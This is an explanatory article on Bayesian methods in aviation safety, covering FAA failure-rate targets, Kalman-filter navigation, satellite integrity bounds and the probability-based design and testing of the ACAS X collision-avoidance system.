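# Bayesian methods and the trustworthiness of AI in safety-critical control

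## Bayes' rule and the failure rates aviation requires

Bayesian methods are statistical techniques that express uncertainty as probabilities and update those probabilities as data arrive. They are named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister and mathematician. Engineers have used them in control systems for decades, such as to estimate an aircraft's position from noisy sensors, and researchers now apply them to neural networks. They are attractive for safety-critical control, meaning the control of machines whose failure can kill people, because if a controller outputs a probability of error with each command, a backup can take over before an error does harm.

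Aviation is a good test of that idea because regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) specify how rarely a dangerous failure may happen. For the worst failures on a large passenger aircraft, the limit is about one in a billion per flight hour.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some data D are in hand:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

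The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the **prior**, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone sees the data. P(D | H) is the **likelihood**, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the overall probability of the data, found by multiplying the prior by the likelihood for every hypothesis the model allows and adding the results. The left-hand side, P(H | D), is the **posterior**.

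Take an engine-fire warning, with figures invented for the arithmetic. An engine catches fire on 1 flight in 100,000. The detector sounds on 99% of flights with a fire, and also on 1 in 10,000 of the flights without one. Now the warning sounds. Many people would put the chance of a fire somewhere near 99%, but Bayes' rule gives

0.99 × 0.00001 / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. Counting flights makes the answer less strange. Ten million flights include 100 fires, of which the detector catches 99, and the remaining flights produce about 1,000 false alarms. So 99 alarms out of roughly 1,099 are real. (The crew should act on the warning anyway, since an ignored fire costs far more than a needless engine shutdown. Bayes' rule supplies the probability, and the decision needs the costs as well.)

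The prior matters as much as the quality of the detector. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular for aircraft manufacturers, lists 2.5 in 10 million flights as an accepted probability for a fire in a lavatory. If the same imaginary detector were in the lavatory, only about one alarm in 400 would be real.

A posterior can also be used to forecast new observations. Suppose the engine has a second detector with the same error rates. The probability that it sounds too is 0.09 × 0.99 + 0.91 × 0.0001, or about 8.9%. This calculation weights the forecast under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's posterior probability. The **predictive distribution** gives such a probability for every possible new observation. If the second detector does sound, the 9% becomes the new prior, and the probability of a fire rises to 99.9%, provided the two detectors give false alarms independently.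 If one leak of hot air can trip both, the second alarm adds very little evidence of a fire.

Four more terms come up constantly in this field:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from noise in the world, and more data does not remove it. Electrical interference that trips a detector at random is an example.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. An engineer with few flight records may not know whether the false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. At the higher rate the posterior in the example falls from 9% to 1%.
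- **Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Out of every 100 warnings with a posterior of 9%, about 9 should turn out to be fires. Calibration on its own does not guarantee usefulness: a display that showed "1 in 100,000" on every flight, alarm or no alarm, would have perfect calibration and no value.
- **Misspecification** is the case in which none of the hypotheses the model allows is true. Say the model contains only "fire" and "no fire, with random false alarms once in 10,000 flights", and the real cause is a hot-air leak. Bayes' rule still divides 100% between two wrong answers, and if the model treats each repeated alarm as fresh evidence, the probability of fire climbs towards certainty.

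### Failure conditions and their target rates

To certify a large passenger aircraft, engineers list the ways its systems could fail, which regulators call failure conditions. They grade each one by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The current US rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024 and brought US requirements largely into line with European ones. Its accompanying circular sets out five classes of failure condition.

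| Class | Effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
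| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

Because the limits are stated with the word "about", the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. Engineers calculate the rate as a fleet average, dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours accumulates 50 million hours, so a condition at the catastrophic limit would have roughly a 5% chance of occurring in that fleet. This fits the FAA's qualitative definition of an "extremely improbable" condition as one that is not expected to occur during the life of the type.

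The figure of one in a billion comes from rough estimates, described in an appendix to the circular. In the 1960s the British regulator, working on Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That allowed one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. Checking the total across every hazard was impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft certified this way have had an acceptable record in service. It says the values are not accident-rate goals.

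The FAA treats the probability calculation as a supplement to engineering judgement. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also not sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

### Building a rate from hardware

Engineers calculate failure rates as low as one in a billion instead of measuring them directly. They use the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough for their rates to be estimated from service records. They start from the failure condition and work down through a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of part failures that could produce it. For each part, they multiply the failure rate by the exposure time, which runs from when the part was last known to be working to when its condition will next be known. Then they multiply the probabilities within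 each combination, add the results and divide by the length of an average flight.

The circular works through an example with a flight of 2.5 hours. One part fails at a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, and its failure is noticed immediately, so the probability that it fails on a given flight is 2.5 in 10 million. Its partner fails at a rate of 4 per million hours, but the failure goes unnoticed until the next check. With 1,000 hours between checks, the probability that the partner is already broken is 4 in 1,000. The product of these probabilities is one in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion per flight hour. Adding the example's six other combinations of failures brings the total to about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, just inside the limit.

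The FAA nevertheless marks that pair as non-compliant. When two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one can stay hidden for more than one flight, the 2024 rule limits the probability of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000. Otherwise too many aircraft would be flying one failure away from disaster without anyone knowing. With these numbers, checking the part every 250 hours would bring its probability of hidden failure down to the limit.

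As with the two fire detectors, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose each of two redundant channels fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion. If 1% of the failures disable both channels, the chance is about one in 10 million, a thousand times higher. A shared power supply can cause such failures, as can a sensor that feeds several systems or a design mistake common to both channels. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

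The inputs are uncertain too. According to the circular, data on component failures are typically not precise enough for accurate estimates, and engineers should err on the safe side. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. It also exempts certain emergency-evacuation equipment from the probability requirements because evacuations vary too much, and asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

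### Why software gets a level

Software is another case where the calculation has no usable input. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli start from the difference between a program and a physical part. Unlike hardware, a program doesn't wear out or break, and its faults are present from the first day. Its errors look random only because the inputs it receives from the outside world are random, and occasionally one of them triggers a fault.

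This means that one can define a failure rate for software. If each input has a probability p of setting off an error, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one error in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

Butler and Finelli apply this to a program that handles ten inputs a second on a ten-hour mission. To keep the chance of failure at one in a billion, p must be no more than about 2.8 in a million billion. Checking whether a real program meets that figure is hard, because a test on a single copy would take more than a million years. Redundancy helps less with software than with hardware, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake on the same input. Butler and Finelli argue that even separately written versions may not fail independently, and that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates.

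Regulators look at how the software was made instead. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing may still find the design errors in a simple system. A complex system has too many internal states to test exhaustively, so its manufacturer may rely on "development assurance", a planned programme of work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

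The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which has five design assurance levels. Level A applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic, Level B hazardous, Level C major and Level D minor, while Level E covers software with no effect on safety. According to *DO-178C Guidance*, a page from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, a safety assessment of the whole system sets the level, which then determines how rigorous the development and testing must be.

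The same page lists failure rates beside the levels. The rate of one in a billion applies to the failure condition on the aircraft, so Level A does not mean that anyone has shown the software to fail less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development metrics such as the rate at which testers find defects. NASA's C. Michael Holloway quotes the reason in a mailing-list post (Holloway (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*): the available methods "do not provide results in which confidence can be placed". By contrast, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 ties its strictest integrity level to a band of 1 to 10 dangerous failures per billion operating hours.

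A design assurance level is therefore indirect evidence, and its value depends on people being able to inspect the design. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that this assumption does not readily extend to systems that learn their task from data.

### Stated uncertainty and actual failure rate

A Bayesian component adds a number that this scheme does not otherwise contain, which is its own estimate of how likely its output is to be wrong. People easily confuse the question of whether that estimate is right with the question of whether an outside observer can establish how often the component fails.

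A camera system might estimate an aircraft's height above the runway and give with each estimate a range that should contain the true height 95% of the time. Over several thousand landings, engineers can check whether the true height falls outside the range about one time in twenty. If it does, they have good evidence that the ranges are calibrated at the 95% level, and the aircraft can use them, for example by abandoning the approach when the range grows too wide. But engineers still have almost no evidence about how often the estimate is wrong by enough to cause a crash, because such an error may not have happened once in the test.

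Many components, such as hydraulic pumps, produce no estimate of their own uncertainty, yet airlines' service records can establish their failure rates quite well.

A component cannot close the gap by computing its own failure rate, because the result holds only if its probability model is right. Suppose the camera system reports a one-in-a-billion chance of a dangerous error on the coming landing. An outside assessor sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is misspecified for this landing, perhaps because the runway lighting is of an unfamiliar kind, and expects a dangerous error once in 100 landings when it is. The assessor's probability of a dangerous error is then at least 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the component's figure. More precise calculation inside the model would not lower the assessor's probability. That would take evidence that the model fits the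 landings the aircraft will make.

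## Kalman filters and error bounds in aircraft navigation

Engineers have used the Kalman filter, a Bayesian method, in flight since the 1960s. The filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, combines a prediction of a vehicle's position with a sensor measurement to produce an estimate with a standard deviation. McGee and Schmidt (1985) report in *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool* that the first publicly known application was at NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s, in studies of how to navigate the Apollo capsule around the Moon. Nearly every inertial navigation system, which tracks an aircraft by measuring its accelerations and rotations, now uses such a filter.

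A Kalman filter's standard deviation is not enough on its own to guide an aircraft down to a runway in cloud, so navigation engineers add tests and much wider error bounds. Most of the safety argument depends on these additions.

### One cycle of the filter

This example uses invented figures and covers only altitude. One second ago, the estimate was 980 ft, with a standard deviation of 24 ft. The filter models errors as Gaussian (following a bell curve), so the true altitude should lie within one standard deviation of the estimate about 68% of the time and within two about 95%.

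The filter first predicts the aircraft's altitude. The aircraft is climbing at 20 ft per second, so it should now be at 1,000 ft. The previous estimate had a standard deviation of 24 ft, and the designers allow a standard deviation of 18 ft for movement caused by gusts. These errors are independent, so their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. The prediction therefore has a variance of 24² + 18² = 900 ft² and a standard deviation of 30 ft.

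The filter then compares its prediction with the altimeter reading of 1,040 ft, which has a standard deviation of 40 ft. Engineers call the difference between the reading and the prediction, here also 40 ft, the **innovation**.

Then it corrects, by moving the prediction part of the way towards the reading. The fraction is the gain:

gain = 900 / (900 + 1,600) = 0.36

new estimate = 1,000 + 0.36 × 40 = 1,014.4 ft

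new variance = (1 − 0.36) × 900 = 576, a standard deviation of 24 ft

In Bayesian terms, the prediction is the prior, the altimeter reading supplies the likelihood, and the corrected estimate with its standard deviation is the posterior. Smith, Schmidt and McGee (1962), in *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position*, demonstrated this equivalence for readings with uncorrelated errors. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory was already using a Bayesian method that processed all observations at once. Kalman's version needs only the last estimate and the newest reading, which suited the small computers a spacecraft could carry.

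A real filter does the same arithmetic with matrices. The lunar version tracked six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. In simulation, it used 20 sightings of the Earth to estimate the spacecraft's position to within about 4.8 km. Smith and colleagues calculated that a simpler curve-fitting method would have needed 156 sightings to be as accurate.

### The standard deviation ignores the readings

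Now suppose the altimeter fails and reads 5,000 ft. The gain is still 0.36, so the estimate jumps to 1,000 + 0.36 × 4,000 = 2,440 ft. Its standard deviation is still 24 ft, because the variance depends on the assumed errors of the prediction and the sensor, not on the reading. The filter's model is misspecified in this case because it does not include the possibility that the altimeter is broken.

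Smaller mistakes in the model are harder to notice. Smith and colleagues added a constant error of 5 seconds of arc, a quarter of the random error they had assumed, to each of the three measured angles in turn. The extra error made almost no difference on two of the angles, but on the apparent size of the Earth it raised the errors in position and velocity by about a third. Their remedy was to have the filter estimate the constant error as another unknown, which works if engineers know such an error may exist and can describe its likely size.

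A filter can also underestimate the error in its predictions. If the designers of the altitude filter had made no allowance for gusts, its standard deviation would fall to about 4 ft after 100 readings, and its gain to about 1%. The filter would then give the altimeter's readings almost no weight, even while the aircraft sank in a downdraught. Evangelidis and Parker, in *Quantitative Verification of Kalman Filters*, call this failure divergence and give numerical instability as another cause. Rounding errors were a serious problem on early airborne computers, and in 1972 NASA flight-tested a "square-root" form of the filter that reduced them.

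### Innovation tests

An innovation test catches the broken altimeter's reading before it affects the estimate. Errors in the prediction and the reading both contribute to the innovation, so its standard deviation should be √(900 + 1,600) = 50 ft. A reading of 1,040 ft gives an innovation of 0.8 standard deviations, which is normal, but the reading of 5,000 ft gives an innovation of 80 standard deviations. A typical rule rejects a reading when its innovation exceeds five standard deviations, or 250 ft in this example. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this five-standard-deviation limit.

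Such a test shows that a reading and the filter's prediction disagree, but not which one is wrong. If the filter has lost track of the aircraft, the test will reject correct readings and keep the bad prediction.

The innovation test also misses slow failures. If the altimeter's error grows by 10 ft every second, the filter follows the drift, and the innovation caused by the fault never rises above 28 ft. After 100 seconds, the altimeter is wrong by 1,000 ft and the estimate by about 980 ft, but the innovation is still too small for the test to detect the fault. Protecting against this requires other sensors or a limit on how fast and how often the sensor can drift.

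### Protection levels

Satellite navigation engineers deal with undetected errors under the heading of integrity. A receiver measures its distance to several satellites and calculates its position from those distances. Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, describe the aviation requirement in terms of three quantities.

- The **alert limit** is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate.
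- The **integrity risk** is the greatest permitted probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning. For a precision approach, a landing approach with vertical guidance, international standards set it at 2 in 10 million per approach, counting an approach as 150 seconds and allowing 6 seconds for the warning.
- The **protection level** is a bound that the receiver calculates from moment to moment. The true error should exceed it no more often than the integrity risk permits.

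The receiver cannot observe its own error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is smaller, the aircraft may use the position. If it is larger, the guidance is unavailable and the crew must do something else, such as abandon the approach. The dangerous case is when the error exceeds the alert limit but the protection level does not.

Under a Gaussian model, the protection level is the standard deviation times a multiplier, which is 5.33 for a risk of 1 in 10 million. A vertical standard deviation of 3 m therefore gives a protection level of 16 m, well below an alert limit of, for example, 35 m.

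In the United States, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) broadcasts corrections to the satellite signals and information about the remaining errors, so the receiver does not have to work out the sizes of the errors by itself. The protection levels in the FAA's *WAAS/GPS Terms and Definitions* are based on these broadcast error estimates. As Walter points out in *WAAS MOPS*, the receiver must still combine these estimates correctly every second to reach the required integrity of 1 in 10 million.

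### Overbounding

The multiplier of 5.33 is reliable only if the assumption about rare errors holds. Suppose that 999 position errors in 1,000 follow the Gaussian and the remaining one comes from a distribution five times as wide, perhaps because a signal bounced off a building. A bound at 5.33 ordinary standard deviations is only 1.07 standard deviations of the wider distribution, so an error from that distribution has a 29% chance of exceeding it. The overall probability of exceeding the bound is then 0.001 × 0.29, or about 3 in 10,000, which is nearly 3,000 times the target.

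Ordinary testing would probably miss this. The wide errors increase the overall standard deviation by only about 1%, so the best-fitting Gaussian hardly changes. In a test of 1,000 independent readings, there is a 75% chance that no error exceeds the bound.

Waiting for rare navigation errors to appear is impractical. GPS World, a trade magazine, calculates that a risk of 1 in 10 million per 150-second approach amounts to one event in 47.5 years of continuous approaches. It calls using a Gaussian distribution to extrapolate to such probabilities "perilous".

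Engineers therefore use **overbounding**, which replaces the best-fitting Gaussian with one wide enough to have at least as much probability beyond any given distance from the centre as the real errors do. In the example, the Gaussian must be about 3.65 times as wide to cover the errors down to a probability of 1 in 10 million. This raises the standard deviation from 3 m to 11 m and the protection level from 16 m to 58 m. The protection level now exceeds the 35 m alert limit, so the aircraft loses its guidance because of errors that affect one reading in a thousand.

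Checking the wider curve only at the 1-in-10-million limit is not enough, as Trilles and colleagues explain, because a position error is a weighted sum of the errors from several satellites, and moderate errors can add up. Suppose each of four satellites independently has an error of either +4 m or −4 m, with equal chance, and the model for each error is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m. Each error is always within the model's 1-in-10-million limit of 5.33 m. But one time in eight, all four errors have the same sign and add up to 16 m, which exceeds the limit of 10.7 m calculated for the sum from the Gaussian model.

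If each satellite's overbound covers its errors at every distance from zero, the combined overbound also covers the position error, provided that the satellite errors are independent, centred on zero, symmetric and most common near zero, and that the overbounds have the same shape. Real errors often have a small constant part, so engineers may use a pair of Gaussians, one shifted to each side. This "paired" overbound does not require the errors to be symmetric or centred.

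As with fault trees, the result depends on independence, and it also relies on data that don't include the rarest events. Gaussian tails shrink so fast that almost any real distribution eventually exceeds them, and in practice engineers verify the overbound only out to a chosen point beyond the required risk.

Researchers have recently tried to cover rare errors without widening the bound so much. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) builds a bound from a Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. Satellite errors often look Gaussian near the center but occur more often than a Gaussian predicts beyond two or three standard deviations, so the combined bound can fit them more closely and give a smaller protection level. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) derives protection against several simultaneous satellite faults when the ordinary errors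 are not Gaussian.

### Combining satellite and inertial data

Overbounding covers the errors of healthy satellites, but not faults such as a failed satellite clock. Advanced receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (ARAIM) handles these by listing the possible faults and recalculating the position without the suspect satellites. If a recalculated position differs from the original by more than a threshold, the receiver withdraws its protection level or excludes a satellite. Otherwise it calculates a protection level that allows for faults too small to cross the threshold.

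Hu and colleagues bound the risk for a protection level PL along one axis with this formula:

risk = 2Q((PL − b₀) / σ₀) + Σ pₘ Q((PL − Tₘ − bₘ) / σₘ)

Q(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than x standard deviations. The first term covers the case with no fault, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the position and b₀ is the largest effect of constant errors. The sum runs over the listed faults, each with a prior probability pₘ, a detection threshold Tₘ, and values of σₘ and bₘ calculated without the suspect satellites. The receiver raises PL until the risk falls to the permitted value.

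The error bounds depend on inputs from outside the filter. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (2019) lists four: the probability that one satellite is faulty, the probability that a whole constellation is faulty, an overbound on the random errors, and a bound on the constant errors. All four must conservatively describe the satellites' actual behavior.

The original form of ARAIM uses only satellite data and treats each moment separately. A filter that includes inertial data builds each estimate on earlier ones, so a faulty satellite reading from ten seconds ago still affects the current estimate. Hu and colleagues review earlier methods that test past and present discrepancies together or calculate which fault would cause the most position error while disturbing the innovations least. They extend ARAIM to a close relative of the Kalman filter that re-estimates the last 15 seconds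 of motion whenever new data arrive.

The tests used cars in Hong Kong, not aircraft. On a 22 km road route, the protection levels contained the true error in all 1,310 of the one-second intervals that had a valid bound. However, about 79% of the horizontal errors exceeded three of the filter's own standard deviations, compared with about 0.3% expected under a Gaussian model. The position was off in roughly the same direction throughout, probably because of a slowly changing error such as signal delay in the upper atmosphere. The filter treated each second's satellite errors as independent noise that would average out. A bound of about 5.5 times the filter's standard deviation left no usable margin.

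Because neighbouring errors were so similar, the 1,310 intervals were equivalent to only about 24 independent samples horizontally and 9 vertically. For this route and a second route through a dense city district, Hu and colleagues could establish only upper limits of 7% to 32% on the chance of exceeding the bound per independent sample, depending on the route and direction. Their target was 1 in 10 million. They describe the perfect score as a consistency check and say that validation needs large independent data sets.

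Hu and colleagues also injected faults. Screening removed a sudden 60 m error in one satellite. An error that grew by 2 m per second, up to 80 m, never crossed the threshold for that satellite, although another check withdrew the protection level for one second. The protection level still contained the position error throughout. However, the method removes only the suspect satellite's current reading and leaves its earlier readings in the estimate. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that one successful test does not show that the method protects against such faults in general.

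*Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) distinguishes integrity, which concerns whether the risk is acceptable for the operation, from credibility, which concerns whether evidence and sound modelling justify the uncertainty figures used to judge that risk. In the road test, the protection levels performed well, but the filter's standard deviation performed poorly.

### Conditions that make the problem tractable

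Aircraft navigation is a favourable case for Bayesian methods, for reasons that can be checked in any other application.

The physics of aircraft navigation is known. Equations of motion predict where an aircraft will be a second from now, and the geometry of the satellites determines how an error in the measured distance to one of them shifts the calculated position. Engineers therefore don't have to learn the structure of the model from examples, though they still have to estimate the size of the disturbances.

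The filter also has few unknowns. Hu and colleagues' version estimates 23 for the current moment, including sensor and clock errors. The possible satellite faults are also few enough to list. On the road route, their system checked about 170 hypotheses each second, covering every fault on its own and every pair of faults. Under the assumed fault rates, the combinations it left out had a total probability of about 1 in 100 billion.

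Engineers also have decades of data on the errors. Aircraft everywhere use the same satellites, and receivers at known positions on the ground can measure the signal errors directly. But these records apply to a particular setting. In the dense city district, where buildings blocked and reflected the signals, Hu and colleagues' horizontal protection level was within its 15 m alert limit only 21% of the time. A neural network that estimated position from camera images could feed the same filter, but it would need its own error records.

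Aviation authorities set the required bound before anyone designs the filter. Engineers therefore know how large an error is dangerous and how often one may occur without a warning, and the crew has a safe alternative when the receiver cannot meet the requirement. An overbound can be much wider than the actual errors on most days and still be useful, as long as the guidance remains available often enough.

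## Collision avoidance computed from a probability model: ACAS X

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) uses uncertain position estimates to decide whether a pilot should climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its designers derived the decision rule from a probability model instead of writing it by hand, and aviation authorities have accepted the version for airliners. This makes it the leading example of a probabilistic decision rule in aviation. The rule depends on predicting what pilots will do, and there are no equations for this as reliable as those for satellite orbits.

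ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners have carried since the 1990s. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they would pass too close, it works out whether a climb or a descent gives more separation, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds. It then issues the mildest instruction that gives enough separation. Many additional rules deal with sensor errors and unusual encounters.

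These rules handle unexpected behaviour badly. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS was telling them to climb, and the other crew descended as TCAS instructed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argues that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the second crew. It also reports that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no collision risk. The rules are difficult to improve because a small change can affect safety and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict.

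### Weighing an alert against a collision

ACAS X assigns a cost to each undesirable outcome and selects the action with the lowest expected cost, the average of the possible costs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 10, and that the probability of a collision in one encounter is 0.002 without a manoeuvre and 0.0002 with one. The expected cost is 20 without an alert and 12 with an alert that the pilot follows, so ACAS X issues the alert.

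No alert: 0.002 × 10,000 = 20

Alert: 0.0002 × 10,000 + 10 = 12

The system therefore alerts the pilot. In a second encounter, the probability of collision is 0.0008 without a manoeuvre and 0.0001 with one. The expected penalty is now 8 for staying silent and 11 for alerting, so the system stays silent even though a manoeuvre would remove seven-eighths of the risk.

With these penalties, an alert is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of a collision by more than 0.001. If the penalty for an alert were 5 instead of 10, the second comparison would be 8 against 6, and the system would alert. Alerts need a penalty because frequent false alarms distract pilots and lead them to distrust the system.

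### Filling the table

A real encounter involves a series of decisions. The system can wait a second for better information, and it can strengthen or reverse an earlier instruction. The designers of ACAS X represent this as a **Markov decision process**, a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty with four parts:

- The **states** describe the situation. For vertical manoeuvres, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
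- The **actions** are the available advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 ft per minute", and the option of issuing none.
- The **transition probabilities** give the chance of each possible next state after each action. The model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random, following a Gaussian distribution, and that the pilot's response time varies.
- The **costs** are large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

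In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include the previous advisory.

Dynamic programming finds the best action in every state by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. In a toy version with invented numbers, the time left before that moment falls in steps of 10 seconds, and altitude changes in steps of 250 ft. The aircraft collide if they are at the same altitude when the time reaches zero. Without an advisory, the altitude difference stays the same with probability 0.8 and moves one step up or down with probability 0.1 each. After a climb advisory, the aircraft rises one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. A collision carries a penalty of 10,000, and each step under an advisory carries a penalty of 10.

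Ten seconds before the possible collision, with both aircraft at the same altitude, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000. Climbing is better, with an expected penalty of 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,010. The same calculation is repeated for the other altitudes, and the results are used to evaluate decisions at 20 seconds. Climbing from the same altitude at 20 seconds has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,010 = 120.

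| Height above the other aircraft | Best action and cost at 20 seconds | Best action and cost at 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | No advisory, 1 | No advisory, 0 |
| 250 ft | Climb, 11 | Climb, 10 |
| 0 ft | Climb, 120 | Climb, 1,010 |

The real calculation works the same way but with up to 10 million states. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, an early version took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. An encounter has more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, but dynamic programming accounts for all of them without listing them.

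Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the best action may be to wait and see which one ends up higher, because an early advisory may send the pilot the wrong way. In a simplified model where pilots always take five seconds to respond, the table contains no alerts for the last five seconds because the pilot couldn't respond in time. Late alerts appear if the model allows faster responses.

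### Using uncertain positions in flight

Engineers compute the table as if the state were known exactly. In flight, the sensors are noisy, so the tracking software supplies a set of possible states, each weighted by its probability. Once a second, ACAS X looks up the cost of each action in every possible state and takes the weighted average for each action.

In the toy example, suppose that 20 seconds remain and the aircraft is probably 500 ft above the other one but might be only 250 ft above it. At 500 ft, the cost is 1 for no advisory and 10 for a climb. At 250 ft, the costs are 109 and 11. If the probability of 250 ft is 5%, the expected cost of no advisory is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 109 = 6.4 and that of a climb is about 10, so the system issues no advisory. If the probability is 10%, the expected cost of no advisory rises to 11.8 and that of a climb is still about 10, so the system advises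 a climb. A system that used only the most likely position would issue no advisory in either case.

This method, known as QMDP, is an approximation because it calculates the costs in the table as if the system will know the exact state from the next second onwards. The costs therefore don't fully account for uncertainty that lasts throughout the encounter.

ACAS X also adds penalties during flight that are not in the table. One discourages descents near the ground. Another prevents two equipped aircraft from moving the same way. The aircraft with the lower identification number chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other aircraft's system then applies a large penalty to climbing. With several intruders, ACAS X judges each action by its worst result against any one of them and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. Because of these additions, the whole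 system may not be optimal even if the table is optimal for its model.

### Testing on simulated encounters

Engineers estimate how often ACAS X would fail by running it through millions of simulated encounters. The encounters come from probability models fitted to radar tracks, including one based on nine months of data from much of the continental United States. These models are Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each variable depends on others, such as how speed depends on altitude. One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and a second generates the changes from one moment to the next.

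The simulations count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Researchers estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The **risk ratio** is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

In the 2012 tests, the risk ratio was 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS, a reduction of about 46%. ACAS X also issued 56% fewer alerts when aircraft were intentionally flying 500 ft apart vertically. But it issued 10,363 advisories on approaches to parallel runways, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. The designers had not included parallel approaches in the model that produced the table, so ACAS X treated aircraft flying side by side to neighbouring runways as a likely conflict.

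*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a later version of ACAS X from studies at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop the system.

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | TCAS near mid-air collisions per 10,000 | ACAS X near mid-air collisions per 10,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, based on US radar data | 6.0 million | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
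| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

In a separate set of about 293,000 encounters, alerts fell from 252,656 with TCAS to 121,267 with ACAS X. Reversals, in which the system sends a pilot one way and then the other, fell from 1,029 to 556.

ACAS X was better in every set of encounters, but the improvement ranged from 17% to 54%. Running more simulations reduces the random error within each set but can't show which set best represents the traffic an aircraft will meet.

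Engineers also replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. These replays depend less on a fitted model, but the recordings come from existing traffic, and engineers still have to assume how pilots would have responded to a different advisory.

### Searching for failures

Most encounters in random simulation end safely. Adaptive stress testing, developed by Lee and colleagues, searches for the most likely way an encounter could end in a near mid-air collision. The search controls the random numbers that determine what the simulated pilots do before they receive an advisory. A reinforcement-learning algorithm tries many sequences of these numbers and concentrates on the promising ones. It receives a reward for causing a near mid-air collision and a penalty for improbable behaviour. If it fails to cause one, it also receives a penalty based on how far apart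 the aircraft remained.

The researchers started from 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18. Several happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued an advisory but before the pilot responded, so an aircraft told to climb while above the other began climbing from below it. In others, a pilot initially manoeuvred against the advisory or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft.

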